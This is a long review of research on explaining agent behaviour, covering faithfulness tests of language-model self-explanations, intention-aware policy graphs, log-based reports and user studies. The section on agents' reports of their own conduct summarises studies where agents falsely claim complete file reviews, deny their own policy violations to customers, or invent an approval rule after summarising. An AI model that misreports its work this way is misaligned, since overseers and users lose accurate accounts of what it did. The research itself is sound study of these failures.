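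Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools for reading the models' activations, including sparse autoencoders, but it did no better at this task than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually contained both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never a statement that one had caused the other.

### What these tests can establish

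In both studies, language models took the place of human listeners, and a language model may ignore the explanation it is given. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with explanations of text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. On several datasets, predictors that saw no explanations or examples matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs. The classifier was wrong in half of these cases, so the predictors must often have made the same mistakes when they attempted the task themselves. Mayne's formula subtracts how well predictors do without an explanation, so this shortcut doesn't create a false gain, but it could hide a real one. When explanations make no difference, either they contained nothing useful or the predictors didn't use them.

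Another approach is to change something that should make no difference and see whether the model's report changes. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the task of submitting data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, the model had to describe its current state and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7. One tool was described as clearing "accumulated state" and resetting the model to a neutral condition, but it only returned a message.

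After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. Opus went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3, although it was no closer to finishing. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. Most of the change came from the tool's description, and two of the four models still showed the change when told to ignore such language.

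This shows that wording alone can shift a model's report while its progress on the task stays the same, so "I feel more confident now" is poor evidence that an agent is making progress. But the title claims more than the experiment tested, because the models reported a state and did not have to give reasons for a decision. Szeider also accepts that the tool's description might have changed some internal state that the models reported accurately.

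Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that existing tests of faithfulness suit self-explanations at all. Many of these tests remove or change part of the input and check whether the answer changes. If an explanation cites a word, for example, deleting that word should affect the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model may give a different answer when run again on the same input, or when only a comma is removed. It may also keep its answer after every relevant word is deleted, by relying on general knowledge. Altered text can also be unnatural, and the model may react to that.

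Some of these objections have practical remedies. Karvonen and colleagues sampled each prompt 30 times and counted only large changes, and Mayne and colleagues took their similar cases from real data. Sensitivity to commas is harder to fix. If trivial edits change the robot's route as often as replacing the glassware does, the glassware can't be singled out as the reason, and a faithful explanation would have to include the fact that the choice was unstable. Mayne and colleagues never saw this kind of uncertainty in a model's explanation.

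Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They suggest treating these explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, such as the evidence for and against a diagnosis. This works well for advice, because a doctor can assess the argument without knowing where it came from, but less well for an action that has already happened. The supervisor could agree that cobbles are bad for glassware and still not know whether the robot will avoid them tomorrow. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves state that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

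### Training models to name what influenced them

Developers could also train models to give better explanations, but nobody can write the correct explanations in advance, because they depend on what influences the particular model. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* by adding something to the question and observing its effect.

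In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take the credit. The model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late, and ask again. They record two labels:

- Influence (I) is 1 if the inserted word changed the answer, and 0 if it didn't.
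- Mention (M) is 1 if the model's new explanation mentions the word, and 0 if it doesn't.

The reward r is 1 if M = I and 0 otherwise. The model therefore earns the reward by mentioning "secretly" if the answer changes to taking the credit, and by leaving the word out if the answer stays the same. The training examples are split evenly between these two cases, so a model that always or never mentions the inserted word earns the reward only half the time.

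The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in this way, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. They scored each model by the correlation between I and M over a dataset, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the model mentions exactly what influenced it. The untrained models scored close to 0. Training raised the score to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on inserted words, and to 0.66 and 0.61 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The models also improved on datasets they had not trained on, but training on one kind of insertion hardly improved scores on the other.

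Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers about whether an insertion changed its decision. The models learned to detect the influence but still didn't mention it when asked to explain their decisions. For hints, the paper reports identical scores for detection after supervised training and for mentions after reinforcement learning, so one pair of figures may be a mistake.

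A more serious weakness is that the researchers computed the influence labels once, from the original model, but training can change which insertions affect the model's answers. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels. The explanations also became shorter. The software detects a mention by searching for the inserted word, so an explanation that named "secretly" only to deny its influence would apparently count as a mention.

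Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting an influence and explaining it. After training on tens of thousands of their claims, both Qwen models became much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their behaviour, about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 judging them from outside. Training them to write full explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A supervisor who was good at judging the robot's behaviour herself would be worse off with these than with the vague explanations the models gave before.

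### Reports of an agent's own conduct

Before the supervisor can ask why the robot did something, she has to know what it did, and language-model agents often misreport this too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and report how they had done it. The files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle, and the instructions did not encourage dishonesty. The researchers checked each report against a log of the files the agent had opened.

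The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs, even though seeing a single line of a file counted as opening it. In 53% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Agents can also deny things they have done. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested language models as customer-service agents for a bank. In a typical violation, the agent processed a credit withdrawal after the permitted period and then told the customer that the period had expired. Two language models judged the conversations and agreed that the agent had denied its own action in 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation. Anyone who read only the messages would have concluded that the agent had correctly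 refused. Models differ widely in how often they misreport their actions. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rules after 12 of 20 violations, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so after none of its 10.

In work from December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. A model that took a forbidden shortcut therefore loses no reward by admitting it. The models seldom failed to confess misbehaviour, but this doesn't show how often they confess to things they didn't do.

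*Split Personality Training* points out that this training alters the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, which could make it worse at that work. Its own method trains honest reporting into a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model does the task. With either method, the supervisor could learn from a confession that the robot had ignored an instruction to wait for the lift, but she would still have to ask why.

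### From single answers to long runs

The tests by Mayne and by Cheah concern one question and one answer, with everything relevant in the prompt. They bear most directly on an agent's individual choices, such as which of two routes to take given a list of parcels. Even for these choices, the tests may overstate how reliable the agent's explanations are. If each of ten explanations independently had a 7% chance of being highly misleading, the chance of at least one would be about 52%. This assumes that the rate for short questions also applies to an agent's decisions, where it could well be higher.

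Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect this in *TriEx*. They had language models explain each move in a poker game and checked the explanations against the move and the state of the game. Explanations were mostly consistent at the start of a hand, when there is little to consider, and became less so in later rounds. The check also penalised omissions, so consistency may have declined partly because there was more to mention.

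After a long run, an agent may no longer have the information it acted on, a further problem that tests of single answers don't cover. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for a long time replaces its history with a summary it has written itself. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes an agent whose summary turned one rejected request into a general rule that it needed approval, though no such rule existed. The agent that continued from the summary asked for confirmation in all four runs, and in none when the researchers rewrote the relevant sentences to say that no approval was needed. If asked why it stopped for confirmation, the agent could have faithfully answered "because I need approval", since that belief did produce the action. But the answer would have misinformed the listener about the rules, and the listener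 would need the original record to find the error.

Changing the input remains the most direct way to test an explanation of one step. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, at one or two dollars. Chaduvula and colleagues observe that developers rarely build such checks into agents. For the delivery robot, an engineer would restore the exact text the model received at 9:38, make a second version with books in place of the glassware, and have the model choose a route 30 times from each. This would test the explanation of the choice at the depot but not of the whole round, because a robot that crossed the courtyard would have reached the law faculty earlier and might have found the lift working. To test an explanation of the whole round, the engineer would need a simulated campus in which the robot could finish the altered round.

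## Explanations reconstructed from behaviour and logs

An engineer can test a robot's explanation by restoring the situation at 9:38 and changing the load, but only with access to the model that chose the route. An accident investigator, or a university that leases the robot, may have only recordings of what the robot did, or a log of the tools it used and the text it wrote. Some methods build explanations from such records without asking the agent anything.

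### Explaining learned policies

Many agents learn their policies by reinforcement learning, from numerical rewards for their actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of actions or a single action. Most work on whole policies tries to make them readable. In 54 papers, the policy has a readable form from the start, such as a set of rules. Another 34 fit a readable substitute, most often a decision tree (17 papers) or a graph (nine), to an opaque policy. Other methods summarise a policy with examples. One of them, HIGHLIGHTS, uses the agent's estimates of future reward to pick important moments, and shows what happened just before and after each.

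An explanation of a single action may reveal little about the agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four goals. They rewarded one agent for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. They penalised the fourth for every moment it stayed alive. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' behaviour and had to pick the right goal from the four.

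| Explanation | Correct answers (25% by chance) |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The forecast helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose, because only that agent expected negative rewards. People were often highly confident in wrong answers. These results support stating an agent's goal instead of leaving people to infer it, although Towers and colleagues did not test a method that does this.

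### Policy graphs with desires and intentions

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, describe a method whose explanations do include the agent's goals, and which needs no access to the agent's software or rewards. An observer records many episodes and reduces each situation to a few facts, such as where the robot is, what it is carrying and whether the lift has come. Each combination of facts becomes a node in a graph. Each edge has a probability, estimated from how often the agent took a particular action at one node and ended up at another.

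The observer then guesses what the agent might want. This method defines a desire as an action in a region of states. For example, "deliver the printer" could be the action of handing over the printer in any state where the robot is at the office door with it. If the recordings show that the robot often reaches the door with the printer but never hands it over, the observer should drop that guess.

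An intention is the probability that the agent will fulfil a desire from its present state. For a desire d and a state s, it is

I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum covers every path p from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire. P(p) is the probability of following that path, and the second term is the probability that the agent takes the desired action a_d at the end of it.

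Suppose an engineer has watched the delivery robot's neural network bring a printer into the law faculty's lobby 100 times. The lift came 60 times, and from inside the lift, the graph gives a 0.9 probability that the robot will deliver the printer. The other 40 times the lift didn't come, and from there the probability is 0.1. The intention in the lobby is therefore

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

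The observer also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability that counts as an intention. When the robot is in the lobby, a threshold of 0.5 yields the answer "I intend to deliver the printer" to the question "What do you intend to do?", while a threshold of 0.7 yields no answer.

The program answers "How do you plan to do it?" by following the edge that leads to the highest intention at each step. In the lobby, the resulting plan goes through the lift and omits the 40% chance that the lift won't come. A second version samples paths at random and also reports failures.

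To answer "Why did you take that action?", the program calculates how much the action should raise the intention value on average. If the robot always calls the lift from the lobby, the average afterwards is still 0.58, so the expected increase is zero. This happens whenever an agent always takes the same action in a given state, because the intention value already averages over what follows that action. In such cases, the program treats the action as a gamble and reports the probability that the intention value will rise, here 60%, and the size of the rise, from 0.58 to 0.9.

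The graph does not support a proper answer to "Why didn't you take the stairs?" if the robot has never tried them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest asking why the robot would take each action and comparing the answers, but acknowledge that this fails when the recordings contain few or no examples of the alternative.

### The choice of threshold

A higher threshold makes the answers more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. The lobby example has 200 moments to explain: 100 in the lobby, 60 in the lift and 40 after the lift has failed to come.

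| Threshold | Moments with an answer | Average probability of delivery in those moments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.90 |

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use "interpretability" for the share of moments with an answer and "reliability" for the average probability. Interpretability in this sense doesn't measure whether anyone understands the answers.

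They tested the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup and serve it. They built graphs from 1,500 episodes and guessed three desires: putting the first onion in a pot, adding another and serving soup. With a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute an intention to one agent 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. In a different kitchen, they could do so only about 15% of the time for agents that specialised in serving, because these agents seemed idle for most of the game. They could attribute no intentions to two agents that could reach neither the pots nor the serving area, because these agents could fulfil none of the listed desires.

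Gaps like these can show an engineer where to look. In one episode, an agent went about 80 steps without an attributed intention. Both pots were full of soup, and the agent needed a plate that its partner hadn't passed across the counter. Later, it stood beside the serving area with soup in its hands and kept trying to pick up an onion. The graph located this odd behaviour but didn't explain it. The researchers' guess is that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear so that plates could come across.

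The reliability figures are averages of the graph's own probabilities, and the formula doesn't check individual episodes to see whether the agent did what the graph predicted. The figures also can't fall below the threshold, because the calculation leaves out every state with a lower value. At a threshold of 0.5, even a useless graph would score at least 50% if it attributed any intentions.

A separate test does compare the graph with the agent. A program copies the agent by choosing actions with the probabilities in the graph, and the researchers compare the two scores. One agent's team scored about 108 points on average. With the two simplest descriptions of the kitchen, the copy scored 108 points lower, so it apparently served no soup. When the description included the partner's position, the copy matched the original. Yet the interpretability and reliability figures for this agent hardly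 differed between the descriptions. A graph can therefore have a good reliability figure and still misrepresent the policy, so anyone who uses one should also run the copy where a simulator is available.

### Policy graphs of driving

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recorded city drives of about 20 seconds each from the public nuScenes dataset. They described each moment by eleven features, including the car's speed and whether a pedestrian or a stop sign was ahead. Their list of desires included safe ones, such as keeping in lane and braking for pedestrians at a crossing, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

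With a threshold of 0.5, the graph attributed at least one intention to the car 75.7% of the time, with 92.0% reliability. Much of that time, the intention was ordinary lane keeping. The graph attributed an intention to let pedestrians cross only 1.0% of the time, with 83.6% reliability, and an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2% of the time, with 90.2% reliability.

The labels for unsafe desires add meaning that isn't in the data. The method records an intention to ignore a stop sign when the car is likely to drive near one without braking or stopping. A car would behave the same way if its cameras missed the sign or its map put the sign in the wrong place. In everyday speech, a driver can't intentionally ignore a sign without knowing it is there, but the graph contains no information about what the car had detected. "Drives past stop signs without braking" would describe the finding more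 accurately.

The dataset caused some odd results. At night, the car never showed an intention to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car's vision may have been poor, the sign labels may be wrong, or the night drives may have taken place in areas without stop signs. In another case, the graph detected a lane change late, and the researchers found that the map was missing part of a lane divider. The graph was useful here for finding errors in the data.

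One of the drives matches Montese's example of a car that brakes when another vehicle cuts in. When asked why the car would brake then, the program answered that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. The researchers think the car was probably avoiding an obstacle or making an emergency stop, but neither desire was on their list. Montese's doctoral paper illustrates the method with a much better answer, that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. The program could give that answer only after someone had added the desire. An increase of 0.008 is small enough to warn a careful reader, but without the figure the program's answer would sound like a real reason.

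### Ease and desire

An intention value can be high because the agent pursues a result or because the result is hard to avoid. In the Overcooked tests, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues included an agent that chose its actions at random. Its reliability was high because in a few states, where it spent less than 0.1% of its time, random moves would eventually fulfil a desire. The very low interpretability figure made the problem visible in this case, but it would not for an agent that spent most of its time in states where the result was easy to reach.

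Montese proposes comparing the intention value with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. If the robot's value in the lobby is 0.58 and the best possible is 0.60, it is doing almost everything it can to deliver the printer. If the best possible is 0.98, perhaps because there is a second lift, it probably isn't trying very hard. This work is still in progress. A graph built from recordings contains the results only of actions the agent has taken, so if the robot never used the second lift, the graph can't show that using it would have helped.

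The highest value doesn't settle the matter without the lowest. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use both. Let P be the probability that the agent's policy will bring about some event, and let P_max and P_min be the probabilities under the best and worst policies for bringing it about. They define

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

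intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices could matter. The intention quotient places the agent between the policy that most avoids the event and the one that most pursues it. They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention if the scope is at least 0.5. The same value of 0.58 can then lead to different conclusions:

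| P_max | P_min | Scope | Quotient | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.96 | Evidence that the robot intends to deliver the printer |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.55 | Not enough evidence |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Not enough evidence, because its choices hardly matter |

Cano Córdoba and colleagues developed these measures for questions of blame. In their simulation, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, because by then it could do little to change the outcome. They therefore generated similar scenarios with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. After 20 of these, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope 0.50, enough to count as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. They also tested two other driving policies in the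 same situation. One had a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intention, and the other's quotient stayed near 0.53 even with 100 scenarios.

This distinguishes what an agent aimed at from what was easy to bring about better than a single probability does, but it requires an accurate model of the surroundings and a usable description of the policy. An outside observer may have neither. A high quotient may also reflect some other aim. For example, a car that drove as fast as possible whatever was ahead might score almost as high as one that tried to hit people. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the agent believed, so they can claim only incomplete evidence of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that presents the same measures, describes the result as a degree of evidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

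### Reports built from an agent's log

Agents that run on language models usually log more than their movements, including searches, tool results and the text the model wrote between actions. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, by Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), describes a program that turns such a log into a structured report and then into a short explanation for users. The program compares the knowledge implied by the agent's actions with the evidence in the log.

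Suppose the supervisor asks a language-model assistant whether the law faculty's lift is working and when the porter goes home. The program processes the log in several stages:

1. It puts the log into a standard sequence of actions and observations, and separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
2. A language model splits the supervisor's request into requirements that can be checked separately. Here they are the state of the lift and the porter's finishing time.
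3. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent's next action treats as settled, and what evidence the log contains for each. Every proposal has to cite an entry in the log.
4. Ordinary code discards proposals whose citations don't exist or are of the wrong kind. An optional further check tests whether the cited text really supports the requirement.
5. More code labels each requirement at each step, using fixed rules.
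6. A language model called the narrator puts the report into words. Its instructions restrict it to what the report contains.

The labels depend on three yes-or-no questions. Did the agent act as if the requirement was settled? Did its own notes or tool inputs contain evidence for it (internal evidence)? Did its tools return any (external evidence)?

| Acted as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
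|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

In the first four rows, the agent's behaviour matches the evidence, and in the last four it doesn't. If the assistant finds a maintenance notice saying the lift is working and reports this, the requirement is externally grounded. If it also says the porter leaves at five, but the log contains nothing about the porter's hours, that requirement is ungrounded. If the notice had given the porter's hours and the assistant had kept searching for them, the label would be missed external evidence.

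"Self grounded" is the most questionable label. If the assistant had noted, without checking, that the porter finishes at five, the program could count the note as internal evidence and class the behaviour as consistent with it. But the note might be a guess, and language models can write convincing reasons that had no effect on what they did. A reader who wants to know whether the answer has a source outside the model should treat the label as a warning.

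### How well the reports matched the logs

Vineis and colleagues tried the program on 548 logs from agents answering questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The researchers ran two agents of their own. One, called ReAct, alternates between reasoning and using tools, and the other follows a plan that it reviews as it goes. They also used published logs from a third agent, taken from a collection called TRAIL.

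They compared the full program with two simpler approaches that used the same language model. One asked the model to fill in the whole structured report from a single prompt, and the other asked it to explain the log directly. Each approach had up to 20 attempts per log. The full program produced an explanation for every log. The single prompt failed to produce a report for 14 logs (2.6%), and the direct approach failed to produce an explanation for 99 (18.1%). Some of the direct approach's failures occurred because the log and instructions exceeded the limit of a free Gemini plan, so a model with a higher limit would probably fail less often.

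To measure fidelity, a person wrote reference reports for 32 of the logs, working from the logs alone. The fidelity score is the share of reference entries that the program's report reproduced exactly.

| Agent | Full program | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Plan-and-act | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| TRAIL | 0.64 | 0.05 |

An entry counted as wrong if any part of it, including the citation, differed from the reference, so a score of 0.08 doesn't mean that 92% of the report was false. Still, 74% of the single-prompt reports scored zero, and none of the full program's did. The score on the TRAIL logs may be lower because they contain mostly the agent's internal reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools.

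People also rated the full program's explanations higher, giving 97% of them a positive rating for overall quality, compared with 31% of those written directly from the log. They rated 73% of the direct explanations positively for completeness, but chose "disagree" for 46% when rating faithfulness to the log. When the narrator worked from a single-prompt report, 90% of its explanations were faithful to that report but only 55% were good overall, since restricting a narrator to its source helps only if the source is right.

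The human evidence comes from only 12 questions, each attempted by two or three agents. The paper refers to "the human annotator", so one person may have done all the rating. A language model rated the explanations for the whole collection, and its ratings also favoured the full program, but they were more lenient than the human's. Of 23 direct explanations that both rated for overall quality, the model approved 83% and the human 22%. The model did better when it could check explanations against the program's structured report, identifying 14 of the 16 that the human considered unfaithful to the log.

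All the tests involved answering questions, which suits the method because a question divides easily into facts to find. Vineis and colleagues expect the program to work for other tasks with suitable logs, but they haven't tested this. A delivery round would be harder because, although "return by eleven" can be labelled open or satisfied, none of the eight labels describes a trade-off, such as the one the robot weighed between 15 extra minutes and the risk to the glassware.

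### Whether the reconstructed reasons are genuine

Langley excluded opaque policies because an explanation should give genuine insight into why an agent acted. A reconstruction from a good log comes closest to providing that insight when the question is about what the agent did and what information it had. For example, if the assistant told the supervisor that the porter leaves at five, she can check the log for a source herself, whatever the assistant says about its reasoning. If the log contains no source, she has learned something important about how far to trust that answer.

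The log is weaker evidence that the agent used the information than that it had it. "Externally grounded" means that a tool had returned support for a requirement by the time the agent treated it as settled. The agent might have given the same answer if the search had returned nothing, because the model had learned it in training. Vineis and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches the log, which is a narrower standard than reporting what produced the decision. To check an explanation against the broader standard, someone would have to remove the search result and run the agent again.

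Motives are even harder to establish. If the robot carried glassware on every recorded round and always took the lake path, the recordings can't show whether it was protecting the glassware or avoiding the courtyard for some other reason. Even without access to the model, the university could send the robot out with only books and record what it does. Each state in the graph would then need to include the load, or the graph would mix the glassware rounds with the book rounds.

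Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions to an opaque agent may not be strictly correct, but consider it practical because people constantly explain behaviour this way. This is a fair defence when the purpose is to predict what a robot will do next, since attributing the wrong motive does little harm if the predictions are accurate. The defence is much weaker when someone has to decide who is to blame for a collision.

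The wording of the answers can hide this difference. In one Overcooked example, the agent is holding a dish beside a finished pot, and its intention to serve soup has a value of 0.82 in the graph. The program answers in the first person, beginning "I want to do Interact for the purpose of furthering" that desire. This sounds like the agent reporting its own reasons, although the answer is derived only from its past behaviour. A more accurate answer would be that, judging from recorded games, an agent in this position has an 82% chance of serving the soup.

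## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can match a log or a planner's record exactly and still be useless to the person who asked for it, so researchers have to test explanations on people. In 2017, Langley and colleagues suggested asking people to rate how clear and suitable an agent's answers are and how much they trust the agent. They also proposed a more objective test, in which people talk to the agent and then predict what it will do in new situations.

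### Liking, trusting and understanding

These measures can conflict. Suppose the delivery robot tells its supervisor, "I always take the safest route." She may rate the answer as clear and trust the robot more. But if it chose the lake path because that path came first in a list, she will mispredict tomorrow's route. If the robot gives the real reason, she can predict its next choice between equally good routes, though she may dislike the answer and trust the robot less.

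A prediction test measures whether people understand, at least in the situations it covers, while a clarity rating measures only whether they feel that they do. The test needs human predictors, so the results Mayne and colleagues obtained with language models don't establish what a person would learn.

Trust is harder to interpret because more of it isn't always better. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, describe trust as calibrated when it matches what a system can do. People who trust a system too little don't use it enough, and people who trust it too much use it for things it can't do. Trust should also depend on the particular decision, since a generally reliable robot may still make a bad one. A study in which the agent is always right can show that an explanation raises deserved trust, but not whether it would also raise trust in a bad decision.

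### Pancakes and a rescue drone

Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* tested the full and contrastive answers that its algorithm draws from a goal-plan tree, after someone had put them into ordinary English. Of the 161 people who responded online, Winikoff excluded 30 who failed at least one attention check and another 27 whose answers to a short question about trust didn't agree with their answers to a longer questionnaire, which left 104.

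Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group received full answers, another contrastive answers, and a third no explanations. When the robot mixed the ingredients by hand, for example, the full answer was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive answer mentioned only the missing mixer.

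Participants trusted the pancake robot and the drone more when given contrastive answers than when given full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive answers and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant. But when all the participants later compared the two answers for each scenario, they didn't consistently prefer the contrastive one.

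| What the system did | Reason in the contrastive answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It had reached the rescuer with the supplies and not yet delivered them | No clear preference |
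| Flew towards the supply depot | It was not at the depot and had no supplies | No clear preference |

Winikoff suggests the foil explains the result for the spatula. The contrastive answer assumed people were wondering why the robot didn't toss the pancake, so it left out the fact that the first side was ready. Anyone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have found the answer unhelpful. The charging station case seems similar. The foil there was charging the battery, so the answer omitted that the battery was low, which is surely what most people would want to know. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

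The two groups that received explanations gave them similar ratings for quality and level of detail. People who read contrastive answers reported better understanding in only one of the six scenarios. That is weak evidence, because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of at least one false positive.

Neither kind of answer significantly raised trust above that of the group that received no explanation. Median trust in both systems was slightly, but not significantly, higher without explanations than with full ones. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who read full answers were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

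Winikoff suggests that an explanation that is too long or complex may reduce trust. This is plausible, but a mismatch in some of the full answers may also have reduced it. In both supply scenarios, the published full answer refers to a task to "guide the first responder", although the drone's task was to deliver something. Participants who noticed this had a good reason to doubt the drone. The mismatch can't explain the results for the pancake robot, or the lower confidence in the charging scenario, which came before the supply scenarios.

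Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so the extra trust that contrastive answers produced was deserved. The study can't show whether those answers would also have made people trust a drone that flew the wrong way. Each group had only about 35 people, who read short descriptions instead of watching a robot. They rated their own understanding and were not asked to predict anything. Excluding people because of their answers about trust could also have affected the comparison, since trust was a main outcome.

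### Advice that children followed less often

People may respond differently to explanations they see for months. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, studied children with type 1 diabetes who used a health app at home for two and a half to three months. There were 48 children, aged 6 to 14, according to the fuller account in Kaptein's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (2020).

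A virtual robot in the app showed each child a list of four activities, such as a quiz or a video, and recommended the one at the top. Each child experienced three versions of this. In one, the robot gave no reason. In another, it said what it wanted the child to learn, such as how to recognise low blood sugar. In the third, it said that it would be happy if the child learned this. The researchers expected explanations to increase motivation, because research on education suggests that people learn more willingly when they know why they should.

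The children followed 23% of the recommendations that came without a reason. They followed 7% of those that mentioned what the robot wanted and 11% of those that mentioned its happiness. Explanations had no detectable effect on how long children played the quiz or how often they asked for another tip.

The evidence for a harmful effect is limited. The comparison of recommendations included only 15 children. Neither type of explanation differed significantly from no explanation after correction for multiple comparisons, although the two types combined did in an additional test.

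Kaptein offers three possible reasons for the result. The children may not have read the longer messages, may have thought they already knew what the activity would teach, or may have resisted being told what was good for them. Children who didn't read the messages and picked activities at random would have chosen the recommended one about a quarter of the time, which is close to the rate without explanations but well above the rate with them. This doesn't rule out the first reason, because children could also close the list without choosing anything.

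If the second reason is right, the explanations worked, because a child who already recognises low blood sugar and skips the lesson has made good use of the information. Counting how often people follow advice would score this as a failure and a child obediently repeating the lesson as a success. The explanations were also questionable because an activity could serve many learning goals and the app picked one at random to mention, so the stated goal may have had little to do with why the robot recommended the activity.

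### The explanation people liked least

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, compared what people liked with what they learned. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated motorway, each giving different priority to changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants watched four short scenes of each agent and then answered questions about which of two behaviours the agent prioritized.

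One explanation was a video of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. Another was a bar chart of how much of each kind of reward the agent expected. Some people saw both. In the first study, a comparison group saw only the scenes.

| What people saw | Correct answers, first study (115 people) | Correct answers, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
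| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Bar chart | 45% | 48% |
| Video and bar chart | 64% | 63% |

The combination was clearly the most informative, but in the second study, where each person tried all three explanations, 53% ranked it last. Most people (57%) liked the video alone best, although people answered the fewest questions correctly with it. Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination demanded too much attention. People always tried the combination after the other two explanations in that study, so practice may have improved their scores and tiredness may have lowered their opinion of it. But practice can't explain the almost identical score in the first study, where each person saw only one type of explanation.

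Satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown the benefit in the first study. People who saw the combination answered twice as many questions correctly as those who saw no explanation, but their average satisfaction rating was 5.29 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the group without explanations. Confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

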